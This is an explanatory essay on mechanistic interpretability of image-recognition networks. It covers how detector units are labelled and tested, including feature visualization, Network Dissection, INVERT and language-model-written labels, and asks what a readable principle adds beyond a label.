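# Can a Readable Principle Explain What an Image Detector Does?

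## Detectors in image networks and the names they are given

An image-recognition network takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Its rules come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the categories people have assigned to a large collection of photographs. The network performs thousands of intermediate calculations to get from the pixels to the scores. Researchers who examine these one at a time find that many respond strongly to one recognisable kind of content, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. They call such a calculation a detector and give it a label that describes what it responds to. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, routinely relies on these labels.

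A detector's label may not explain how the detector works. In an invented example, a researcher runs a hundred thousand photographs through a network, records one intermediate number for each, and sorts the photographs by that number. The top fifty all show blue birds, so she labels the number "blue-bird detector". Photographs of brown birds produce a number close to zero. Some step between the pixels and the number must separate the two kinds of bird, but she cannot tell from the fifty photographs what that step is. The network may combine signs of a bird with signs of blue. It may measure a texture peculiar to blue plumage, without using the bird's outline. Or it may respond to birds of any colour and then subtract for colours other than blue.

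In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah raised the same doubt about a real detector, a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of dogs. He asked how anyone knows that it detects dog heads, when it might be a snout detector that takes in a wide area, or a detector of some fur texture found only on heads.

### Units, layers and features

The intermediate numbers come from units, which many papers call neurons. A unit multiplies the output of each earlier unit by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

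y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here the x's are the outputs of the earlier units, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the threshold, which turns negative values into 0. An earlier unit excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. Suppose a blue-bird unit has two inputs, one for blue and one for feathers, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −1. A blue bird with blue at 0.9 and feathers at 0.8 gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A brown bird with no blue and the same feathers gives −0.2, which becomes 0. A blue wall, with blue at 1 and no feathers, also gives 0.

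In most image networks the weighted sum takes the form of a convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. At position p,

y(p) = ReLU(b + Σ_c Σ_d w_c(d) · x_c(p + d))

where c runs over the units of the previous layer and d over the places in a small window, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. Each unit therefore produces a whole map of numbers, one per position, and the link between an earlier unit and a later one is a little grid of weights, 25 of them for a 5-by-5 window. A positive number in the upper left of the grid means that the later unit responds more when the earlier one is active up and to the left. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that excites the unit in one corner of a photograph excites it in the other corners too.

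Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before, so an early unit depends on a few neighbouring pixels and a late one on a large part of the picture. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe the usual progression from edges in the early layers to textures further on and images resembling whole objects at the end. They add that units in the middle layers cannot always be given a meaningful description.

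A researcher can label either a single unit or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of several units in the same layer, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set the agenda for much of the later work, uses the word "feature" for both. A detector is a feature that responds strongly to one kind of content.

### InceptionV1 and the vision transformer

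Most of the early research on detectors concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described this 22-layer network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. For about 6.67% of photographs, the right category was not among the network's five best guesses, according to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019). The network is built around the Inception module, which runs convolutions with windows of several sizes side by side and merges their results into one layer. It is small, with 7 million weights against 60 million for the earlier network AlexNet, according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). It still has roughly 10,000 units, and Olah estimated in his talk that his team understood about 3,000 of them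 quite well. Many of its larger convolutions come after a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the previous layer to fewer channels. To get a single grid of weights between two units, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two convolutions together. They acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU in between.

The vision transformer works differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut a picture into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and fed the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network that had already become standard for text. Information passes between patches through an operation called attention. For each patch the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short lists of numbers. Patch t then takes from patch s a share

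a(t, s) = softmax(q_t · k_s / √d)

of its value, where d is the length of the lists and the softmax turns the scores for all patches s into positive shares that add up to one. After attention comes a block of ordinary units that treats every patch by the same rule. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, set out, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers take as input. For someone tracing a detector the important difference is that training fixes the weight between two positions in a convolution, whereas the share that one patch takes from another changes with the picture. A single grid of weights no longer describes the connection.

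### When one unit has several meanings

Many units have more than one meaning, though the blue-bird researcher assumed that hers has only one. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, numbered 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. To check whether a common trait explains this, they looked at images optimised to excite the unit. These contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape. They call such units polysemantic. A single label can't describe a polysemantic unit, and every weight attached to it is also hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

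One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. For example, two units define a plane, and three features can lie along directions in it that are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The network can therefore recover all three features from two units, provided that they occur one at a time. If two occur together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With more units, many more features can be stored with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a real instance in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads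 the car signal over units that mainly respond to dogs. This causes little confusion because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same spot in a photograph.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, at least for the large language models that Barez and colleagues focus on. They point out that polysemantic units do not prove superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

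If superposition does occur, the natural objects to label are directions, and a researcher needs some way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is the most common tool. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each list of activations h as a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

in which the φ's are a large learned set of directions and nearly all the α's are zero for any given input. Its training penalises errors in the sum and also penalises the use of many directions at once. Barez and colleagues report that the directions often have a single meaning where the units do not, but also that many may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the network does. Even a good direction still needs a label, and finding it does not explain how the earlier layers compute it.

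A label also does not show that the network uses the detector. The network might sort blue birds just as well without the blue-bird unit, even if that unit's label is entirely accurate. Researchers can test this directly by ablation, which means removing a unit, for example by setting its output to zero for every picture, and measuring how the network's answers change. Barrett and colleagues review such experiments on image classifiers. How sharply a unit responded to one category had little relation to how much overall accuracy fell without it. It was weakly related to the fall in accuracy on the single category that suffered most, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many were unimportant.

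### What, how and with which weights

Three questions about the blue-bird detector are easy to confuse: what it responds to, what method the network uses to compute that response, and which weights implement that method.

The earlier unit, which adds blue to feathers and subtracts 1, shows why these questions need separate answers. Suppose a second unit does the same but has an extra input for brown, with a weight of −1. Both units give 0.7 for the blue bird and 0 for the brown one, so they get the same label. But for a bird with a blue back and a brown breast (blue 0.6, feathers 0.8, brown 0.5), the first gives 0.4 and the second gives 0, because they use different methods. Networks can also use the same method with different weights. If a network carried its blue signal on two earlier units, each with a weight of one half, the sum would be the same.

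David Marr, a neuroscientist who helped found the computational study of vision, raised this problem about the brain in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). Physiologists had found cells in monkeys that respond to hands, and people joked about a "grandmother cell" that would fire only at the sight of one's grandmother. Marr argued that finding such a cell would show that it exists, but not why it exists or how the brain builds it from the outputs of other cells. He added that "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one."

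Marr's remedy was to separate three levels of explanation, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for example that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does the computation. The register holds prices as decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to determine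 the next.

The three questions about a detector roughly follow this scheme, but the differences matter. Marr's top level includes a reason. "Blue-bird detector" gives none, and a list of the photographs that activate the detector most strongly is closer to what he said physiology provides, a description of how cells behave. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, put the study of what a network represents on Marr's middle level, next to the study of its algorithms. They also warn against an empty use of that level. One can always call the activations the representation and running the network the algorithm, but this is true of every network and explains none of them. An answer to the "how" question has to be shorter than the network and use quantities a person can recognise.

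The lower boundary, between algorithm and hardware, is no sharper. Weights are not hardware in the way transistors are, since the same weights run on any suitable chip, but they are much more detailed than anything Marr would have called an algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. Marr's earlier scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), may fit them better. It had four levels, with one for mechanisms such as adders and memories between the algorithm and the basic components, and a network's weights fit fairly well there.

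Still, different arrangements of weights can carry out the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier analyses had found different circuits (chosen sets of features and the connections between them) in different networks, and the paper identifies one abstract algorithm common to them. It assigns this algorithm to Marr's computational level, which suggests how loosely people use his terms. Even if a list of the weights behind a detector were complete and correct, it could still leave out the method they carry out.

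Olah and colleagues argue that someone who knows what the units respond to can read algorithms directly from the weights, and for curve detectors they support this claim with a version whose weights they set by hand. Two years earlier, Barrett and colleagues had observed that complete access to a network's weights and activations had not yet led to an understanding of the solutions it learns. The two positions are compatible, because a reader can't interpret a weight of −1 between two units without knowing what the units measure. In his talk, Olah accordingly puts the units first and the weights second. The blue-bird researcher would have to label the units that feed her detector, and the units that feed those, and any mistake in a label would carry over into her account of the network's method. The value of such names depends on whether she can use them and the weights to get from what the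 detector responds to, to how the network computes the response.

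## What a label claims and how it is tested

A researcher who calls a unit a blue-bird detector makes at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The first, causality, is that blue birds themselves excite the unit, rather than something that often appears in the same photographs, such as a branch. The second, generality, is that the unit responds to many kinds of blue birds, near and far, perched and flying. The third, purity, is that nothing else excites it much. A unit that responds only to blue jays facing left satisfies causality and purity but lacks generality. One that responds to every blue bird and also to blue cars fails only on purity.

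*Zoom In* (2020) draws these distinctions in its study of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. It suggests that people who argue about whether a unit detects something often have different claims in mind. It is fairly easy to show that a curve is present whenever such a unit fires strongly, but this does not settle any of the three claims. The paper also claims that the ten units, as a group, cover curves of every orientation.

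### Strongest images

Most labels, like the blue-bird label, begin with someone looking at the photographs that give the highest outputs, commonly the top nine. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reviews the drawbacks of this practice. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, we can't tell from that photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The top nine may also show only one of several kinds of content that excite the unit. For example, one face unit in a version of the network AlexNet responded to both human and lion faces.

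The researcher has to test the bird and the branch separately, because more photographs of birds on branches would not show which one the unit detects. She can show the unit birds in flight and bare branches, or paint out the bird in one copy of a photograph and the branch in another. If the output stays high without the bird and drops without the branch, the unit is a branch detector. To find other kinds of content that the unit responds to, she has to look beyond the nine images with the highest outputs and sample images from the whole range.

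### Feature visualization

Instead of searching a collection, a researcher can construct an image that excites the unit. This is feature visualization, also called activation maximization. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's output a(x):

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

Here x_t is the image after t steps and ε is the size of a step. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. On its own it usually produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all. The usual remedy, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, is to subtract a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and look for

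x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

R might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, so that smooth images are penalised less. Other versions shift and rotate the image between steps, or search only among images that a second network, a generator, can produce. All of these make the result easier to recognise, but some of what a viewer recognises comes from the penalty or the generator rather than the unit.

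Feature visualization is appealing mainly because it helps identify what causes a detector's output. Photographs of birds often include branches and sky, but optimisation favours only features that raise the output. If the resulting image has feathers and a beak but no branch, that is evidence that branches do not raise the output.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which such evidence is worthless. Take two output units of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to donuts (D). The team trained a small classifier E to give 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualization. This is an easy task, because the optimised images look artificial at every step, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. They then wired up a new unit A, in effect as

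B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to 0 and lets the feather signal through C. During feature visualization E is 0, which silences C, so the optimiser draws a donut. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a donut. When the team replaced every output unit in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

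Nobody is likely to have planted such a circuit in an ordinary network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined InceptionV1 as trained. They reasoned that if an optimised image of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity at each layer, scaled so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers tested only output units, which are many layers from the pixels. Optimised images and photographs probably have less room to activate a curve unit through different earlier units, because it is only a few layers in, but the researchers did not test this.

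Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general mathematical argument. Feature visualization looks for the input at which a function is largest, but you learn little about the rest of a function from the location of its maximum. Suppose two units both give their highest output, 1, for the same image of a blue bird and their lowest, 0, for the same image of a grey wall. The first might give 0.9 for every other bird and the second 0.1, yet their visualizations would be identical. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the best and worst images of a neural network unit, and its outputs for them, guarantees no better prediction for a new image than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's output range. It doesn't even guarantee that you can tell which end of the range the output will be nearer to. The same holds for much simpler functions, including convex ones. These are worst-case results,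 so visualizations may still be informative for most of the units that training produces.

A researcher can catch a misleading visualization by running the same layer-by-layer comparison on the unit she is studying, and by checking whether the label predicts the unit's response to photographs she has not yet seen. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a label. Experiments with people support this advice. Participants see some images that excite a unit strongly and others that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images also excites it strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reports that people have consistently found this harder with feature visualizations than with the natural images that excite the unit most.

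### The behaviour of curve unit 3b:379

The 2020 study of curve units used feature visualization and several other tests. Some of these required manual work, so the team concentrated on one unit, number 379 in layer 3b. Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the team added a term to the optimisation that rewarded variety among the images. If the unit had responded about equally to several kinds of content, some of the images should have shown something other than curves.

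They then looked at how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive, meaning the unit fires, in about 11% of cases. High outputs are exponentially rarer than low ones. Images sampled across the range changed gradually. Those with the highest values contained curves much like the one in the visualization. Those with weakly positive values had curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed. Images with values near zero mostly had straight lines or no arc, and those with the most negative values had curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's best orientation.

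Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly were of clocks, which raises the same doubt as the bird on the branch. To address this, the team used attribution, which divides a unit's response among its inputs. Before the ReLU, each earlier unit contributes its output multiplied by the connecting weight. The team used feature visualization to turn these contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

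For the next test, one of the researchers sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's outputs. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each band of 100 in the unit's value, so that the rare strong responses had enough examples. There were four groups:

- curves in roughly the unit's preferred orientation that cross most of the image
- imperfect curves, with at least one significant defect such as an angle or too little bend
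- unrelated images with no curve
- opposing curves, turned by more than 45 degrees

The groups separated cleanly by output, and when the unit fired strongly the image nearly always contained a curve. But strong firing is so rare that it hardly shows on a plot of how often each output occurs. The unit is usually silent or barely active, even on most of the images that the labeller called curves, at least partly because of labelling errors. A count of firings would therefore be a poor measure of the strong responses, which have the largest effect on later layers.

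The team instead used each output's contribution to the expected value, which is the output multiplied by its probability. Suppose a unit gives 10 at 9% of positions, 600 at 1% and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value, or average output, is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 600 = 6.9. The strong responses are a tenth of the firings but supply 87% of the average (6 of 6.9). This is a reasonable measure of influence because later units add up weighted outputs, so an output of 600 counts sixty times as much as an output of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected output of 3b:379.

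The other 45% comes from images that the labeller did not recognise as either. The team explain it by labelling errors and by noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they applied attribution to such images, they found faint curves in many of them. The labeller had also begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and found it hard to tell whether subtle curves were real. Straight edges and angles probably account for some of the rest, since the unit responds to them partially. On this view, edges and angles are weak cases of the same content, so they do not count against the unit's purity.

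Still, 45% is a large share to attribute to error. The attribution pictures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because feature visualization draws them from the outputs of earlier units that respond to lines and curves. A patch of fur that happened to excite those units might also look like a curve. Asking several people to label the leftover images, and then erasing the supposed curves from them, would show whether the unit has another function. The team concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

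Drawn images gave clearer results. The team generated simple curves and varied their orientation and bend, so there was no clock face or fur for the unit to respond to. Some of these curves raised its output to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. This is the best evidence for causality. It also supports generality, because the unit responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and filled interiors made little difference. Angles excited the unit less than curves did, and rounding the angles off increased its response. When the team rotated photographs of curves, the output of each of the ten units fell as its neighbour's rose, as the claim about the group requires. However, barely visible changes in a drawn curve sometimes moved the output by several standard deviations, so the unit's generality has gaps that a person would not expect.

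Drawings can mislead too. When tested on drawn curves, unit 4a:406 in the next layer looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with two unexplained responses at other angles. The team needed photographs to discover that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" is the better label.

### Overlap with labelled images

The team spent months on the curve units, which is impractical for a network with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked, usually pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit k they found the threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. The positions above it, enlarged to the size of the image, form a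 mask M_k. They compared the mask with the region L_c that people had marked for concept c:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The score is called intersection over union, and the sums run over the images. The unit receives the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose the mask of a unit covers 10,000 pixels and people have marked 40,000 pixels as bird. If 6,000 pixels are in both, the union is 44,000 and the score is 0.14. If only 2,000 are in both, the union is 48,000 and the score is 0.042, which is still high enough for the label "bird" although 80% of the unit's active area lies elsewhere. A unit can therefore have a label from Network Dissection and still have poor purity. The method helps with the branch problem, because the human markings distinguish a bird from the branch beneath it, as long as someone has marked both. It cannot assign a label for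 a concept that is missing from the collection.

Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had been able to interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first.

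Another way to score a label is to measure how well the unit separates images with the content from images without it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called INVERT. It pairs every image that has the content with every image that lacks it, and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the image with the content gives the higher output. This fraction, the AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for chance. If two blue-bird photographs give 5 and 3 and two others give 4 and 1, the blue-bird photograph has the higher output in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. INVERT needs labels only for whole images. It can also join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", so "bird and blue" is a possible label even if the collection has no entry for blue birds.

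Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT and Network Dissection on output units, whose correct labels are known because training assigned them. On InceptionV1, INVERT gave the correct label for 82.2% of the output units and Network Dissection for 19.7%. On two networks that label every pixel, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

INVERT also tests whether a score could have arisen by chance, but a label can pass this test even when many images outside the label score higher than images that fit it. One unit in the network ResNet-18 received the label "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. Of the 50,000 test images, 150 (0.3%) belonged to these categories. An AUC of 0.96 means that the average one of them ranks below about 2,000 of the other images. When Bykov and colleagues required a broader label, the same unit was labeled as detecting recreational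 vehicles and trucks other than pickups, with an AUC of 0.92. The choice between the two labels depends on how broad a label the researcher wants.

A more basic objection is that a single unit may not be the right thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the images that gave the highest values for units in a layer and for random directions in its space of activations. They used handwritten digits in one experiment and photographs in another. In both, the images for a random direction appeared to share a theme, just as those for a unit did. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to particular units. If they are right, finding a theme in fifty photographs is poor evidence that the blue-bird unit is special.

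They judged rows of images by eye, and people are good at finding themes. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison by counting how many different concepts had a matching detector. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This replaces each unit with a random direction but loses no information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. If every direction were equally meaningful, the count should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. A researcher can run this control on her own unit by labelling a few hundred random directions with the same method and checking whether the unit's score stands out.

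The result does not show that single units are the best choice. Klindt and colleagues grouped images by their activations in an early layer of a network trained on small photographs, and used the centres of the groups as directions. The images with the highest activations along these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single units did. The researchers measured resemblance automatically, and their measure agreed only moderately with human judgments (AUC at most 0.71).

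### Content that lowers the output

The methods described so far look for content that raises a unit's output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study content that lowers it. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image reduces the unit's output. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and something, such as other content or the bias, that keeps its output up when the concept is missing. One of the two invented blue-bird units described earlier fits this definition because it subtracts brown. The images that activate it most strongly would not show this, because they contain no brown.

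Their test reverses the usual procedure by looking for the image, or the patch of a real photograph, that makes the unit's value before the ReLU as low as possible. They then paste that patch into a corner of photographs that activate the unit. In the last layer before the classifier of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the average output on such photographs was 0.18. It fell to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with one of the least activating patches. The difference between the two patch types was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, all 512 in another convolutional network, and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer.

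These counts are easy to overinterpret, because nearly every unit has some negative weights and so should have some content that suppresses it. Few units are likely to exist mainly to register an absence. Unit 3b:379 also has its lowest values for opposing curves, but "curve detector" is still a fair label for it. The examples from Hesse and colleagues are more informative than the counts. A channel important for recognising border collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large dog. For a unit of this kind, a label that names only the border collie omits the suppressing features, which also help determine its output.

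They also checked whether suppression affects the network's answers. For each correctly classified photograph, they took the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one channel can excite others, for instance by showing a different dog. When they allowed only changes that raised no unit's output, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so suppression alone has a real but much smaller effect.

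The word "not" in an automatic label does not replace this test. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas labels each unit with a logical formula, which can include "not", based on where the unit is active. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in content that these formulas marked with "not", the output fell no more than it did with a random patch. In these formulas, "not" means that the unit is inactive where the content appears, which is also true of content that has no effect on the unit.

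### Labels written by language models

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the newer methods that produce labels in ordinary language. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to compare a unit's outputs with a list of concepts that the user supplies. MILAN works without a list and searches for a description that fits the regions where the unit is active more closely than it fits images in general.

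Their own study, from September 2026, asks whether written labels can predict what the features of sparse autoencoders respond to. They trained three types of autoencoder on three image networks and three sets of photographs, one of which consists entirely of birds. That made 27 combinations, each with 12,288 features, of which they examined up to 200. The procedure for one feature has four steps:

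1. They divide the images that excite the feature most into a 4-by-4 grid, and a captioning model describes each square in words.
2. A language model reads the captions from five of the images, together with the feature's output on each square, and writes a label.
3. The language model then sees the label and the captions from ten other images, five that excite the feature strongly and five at random, and predicts the output for every square.
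4. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

Prediction is a more demanding test than asking whether a label sounds right. The average scores were low, from 0.02 to 0.43 depending on the combination. The captions carry relevant information, since shuffling them in one combination lowered the average from 0.35 to about −0.01. But they also lose a good deal of information, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a poor caption rather than an uninterpretable feature. The autoencoders may also contribute to the low scores. Two of the three types were not very sparse, with about half of the features active at any time in one and a fifth in the other. The third type used under 1% at a time and had most of the highest scores, between about 0.28 and 0.43.

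To compare the procedure with human judgment, the researchers asked 21 people to describe two features from the bird photographs, and kept the answers of the 16 who wrote usable descriptions. Most participants described the features as "branches" and "water", as did the language model. Participants then predicted the outputs on new images. Their average scores were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, against 0.66 and 0.88 for the model. Across 14 images, the model tended to do well where people did well, with a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very strong. Two features with such obvious subjects are also weak evidence about the thousands of others.

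Whether an autoencoder makes a network easier to label can depend on the measure of interpretability used. Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. This score did not correlate strongly with the prediction score across the 27 combinations. For the last layer of one network on the bird photographs, the autoencoder's features scored higher than the original units on prediction (0.35 versus 0.28) but lower on monosemanticity (0.050 versus 0.060).

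A label can have a good prediction score and still fail on purity. Half of the test images are random, so a label gets credit just for distinguishing the scenes that activate the feature most from unrelated ones. The language model labelled one feature as a response to green vegetation, and the label scored 0.76, far above the average. But one of the examples the model was given before it wrote the label was a square described as blue sky with white clouds. The feature's output there was 6 out of 10, the same as for a curled green leaf and higher than for a field of grass. The caption may have missed some leaves at the edge of the square. Testing the feature on photographs of open sky without plants would show whether it also responds to sky.

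## What a readable principle adds to a label

An accurate label can fit several mechanisms. Suppose the blue-bird detector works in one of four hypothetical ways. In the formulas, blue(p) and bird(p) are the outputs of two earlier units at position p in the picture. Each is 1 where the content is present and 0 elsewhere.

- A requires blue and a bird at the same place. Its output is the largest value, over all positions p, of ReLU(blue(p) + bird(p) − 1).
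- B requires blue anywhere and a bird anywhere. It adds the largest value of blue in the picture to the largest value of bird, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU.
- C compares the picture with stored patterns for three species, the blue jay, the eastern bluebird and the indigo bunting, and gives 1 if any of them matches.
- D measures the texture of blue feathers and gives 1 if that texture appears anywhere.

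The label "blue-bird detector" seems to fit all four, but they respond differently to some images:

| Image | A: same place | B: anywhere | C: stored species | D: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparrow beside a blue car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue-dyed chicken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loose blue feather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table assumes that the bird unit stays at 0 for a feather without a bird attached.

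Ordinary photographs would hardly distinguish the four mechanisms. Most pictures of blue birds are like the jay and give 1 under all four, and most other pictures are like the lawn. Dyed chickens and loose blue feathers are so rare that a hundred thousand photographs may include too few for anyone to notice. B is the easiest to identify because it also responds to a brown bird against a blue sky, but a collection taken in woods and gardens might contain few such pictures.

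The difference between A and D comes up in disputes about real networks. Olah and colleagues observe that people often lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that is highly correlated with the object. They also report circuits in InceptionV1 that apply simple logic, such as AND and OR, to visual features. In these terms, A is an AND applied at each position and C is an OR over species.

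A network may also use several mechanisms together. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes cases where a label in the singular suggests one self-contained mechanism but researchers found several that interact. A blue-bird unit that added the outputs of A and D would give 2 for the jay and 1 for the loose feather. A researcher who knew only about A would be right about most photographs but could not explain the unit's response to the feather.

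### Tests for a readable principle

A readable principle is a statement of how a detector works that is short enough to understand and exact enough to use. It should pass five tests:

1. It names the intermediate quantities, such as blue and bird.
2. It states the rule that combines them.
3. It is far shorter than the weights it describes.
4. It predicts the responses to new images, and how those responses change when someone edits the weights.
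5. It is sufficient to rebuild the detector.

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) writes that many neuroscientists want an explanation to be a compressed set of steps that a person can follow. She argues that they should test any such explanation by using it to design new experiments, because convincing stories are easy to find in a complicated system. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding."

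The test with edited weights comes from Olah and colleagues, who hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit will do. It can separate mechanisms that no photograph could. Compare A with a detector that starts from birds of any colour and subtracts a signal for the absence of blue:

ReLU(bird(p) − notblue(p)), where notblue(p) = 1 − blue(p)

Since bird − (1 − blue) equals blue + bird − 1, this detector gives the same output as A for every picture. Setting the weight from the colour unit to zero in both detectors turns A into ReLU(bird(p) − 1), which is 0 for every picture, and turns the other into ReLU(bird(p)), which responds to every bird. A researcher who had only watched the responses before this change could not tell which result to expect.

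A does well on the tests. If the detector is a unit with a 5-by-5 window on 200 earlier units, it has 5,000 weights, but A describes it with two quantities and one line of arithmetic. A also lets us predict the results of edits. For example, doubling the weight on blue turns the sum into 2·blue + bird − 1, so the detector would start to respond to blue cars. Anyone who already had a blue unit and a bird unit could rebuild the detector from the formula.

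B passes to the same extent as A but makes different predictions. Suppose the detector is edited to read blue 50 pixels to the left of where it reads bird. A predicts that the detector would stop responding to a blue jay on grass if the jay were less than 50 pixels wide, while B predicts that it would still respond.

C names its quantities and its rule, but its full description is too long to read. If each stored pattern is a 30-by-30 patch of coloured pixels, it contains 2,700 numbers, and the three together contain 8,100. The one-line description of C is short because it omits these numbers, but nobody could rebuild the detector or calculate how well a half-hidden jay would match without them. C would become readable only if the patterns themselves had short descriptions.

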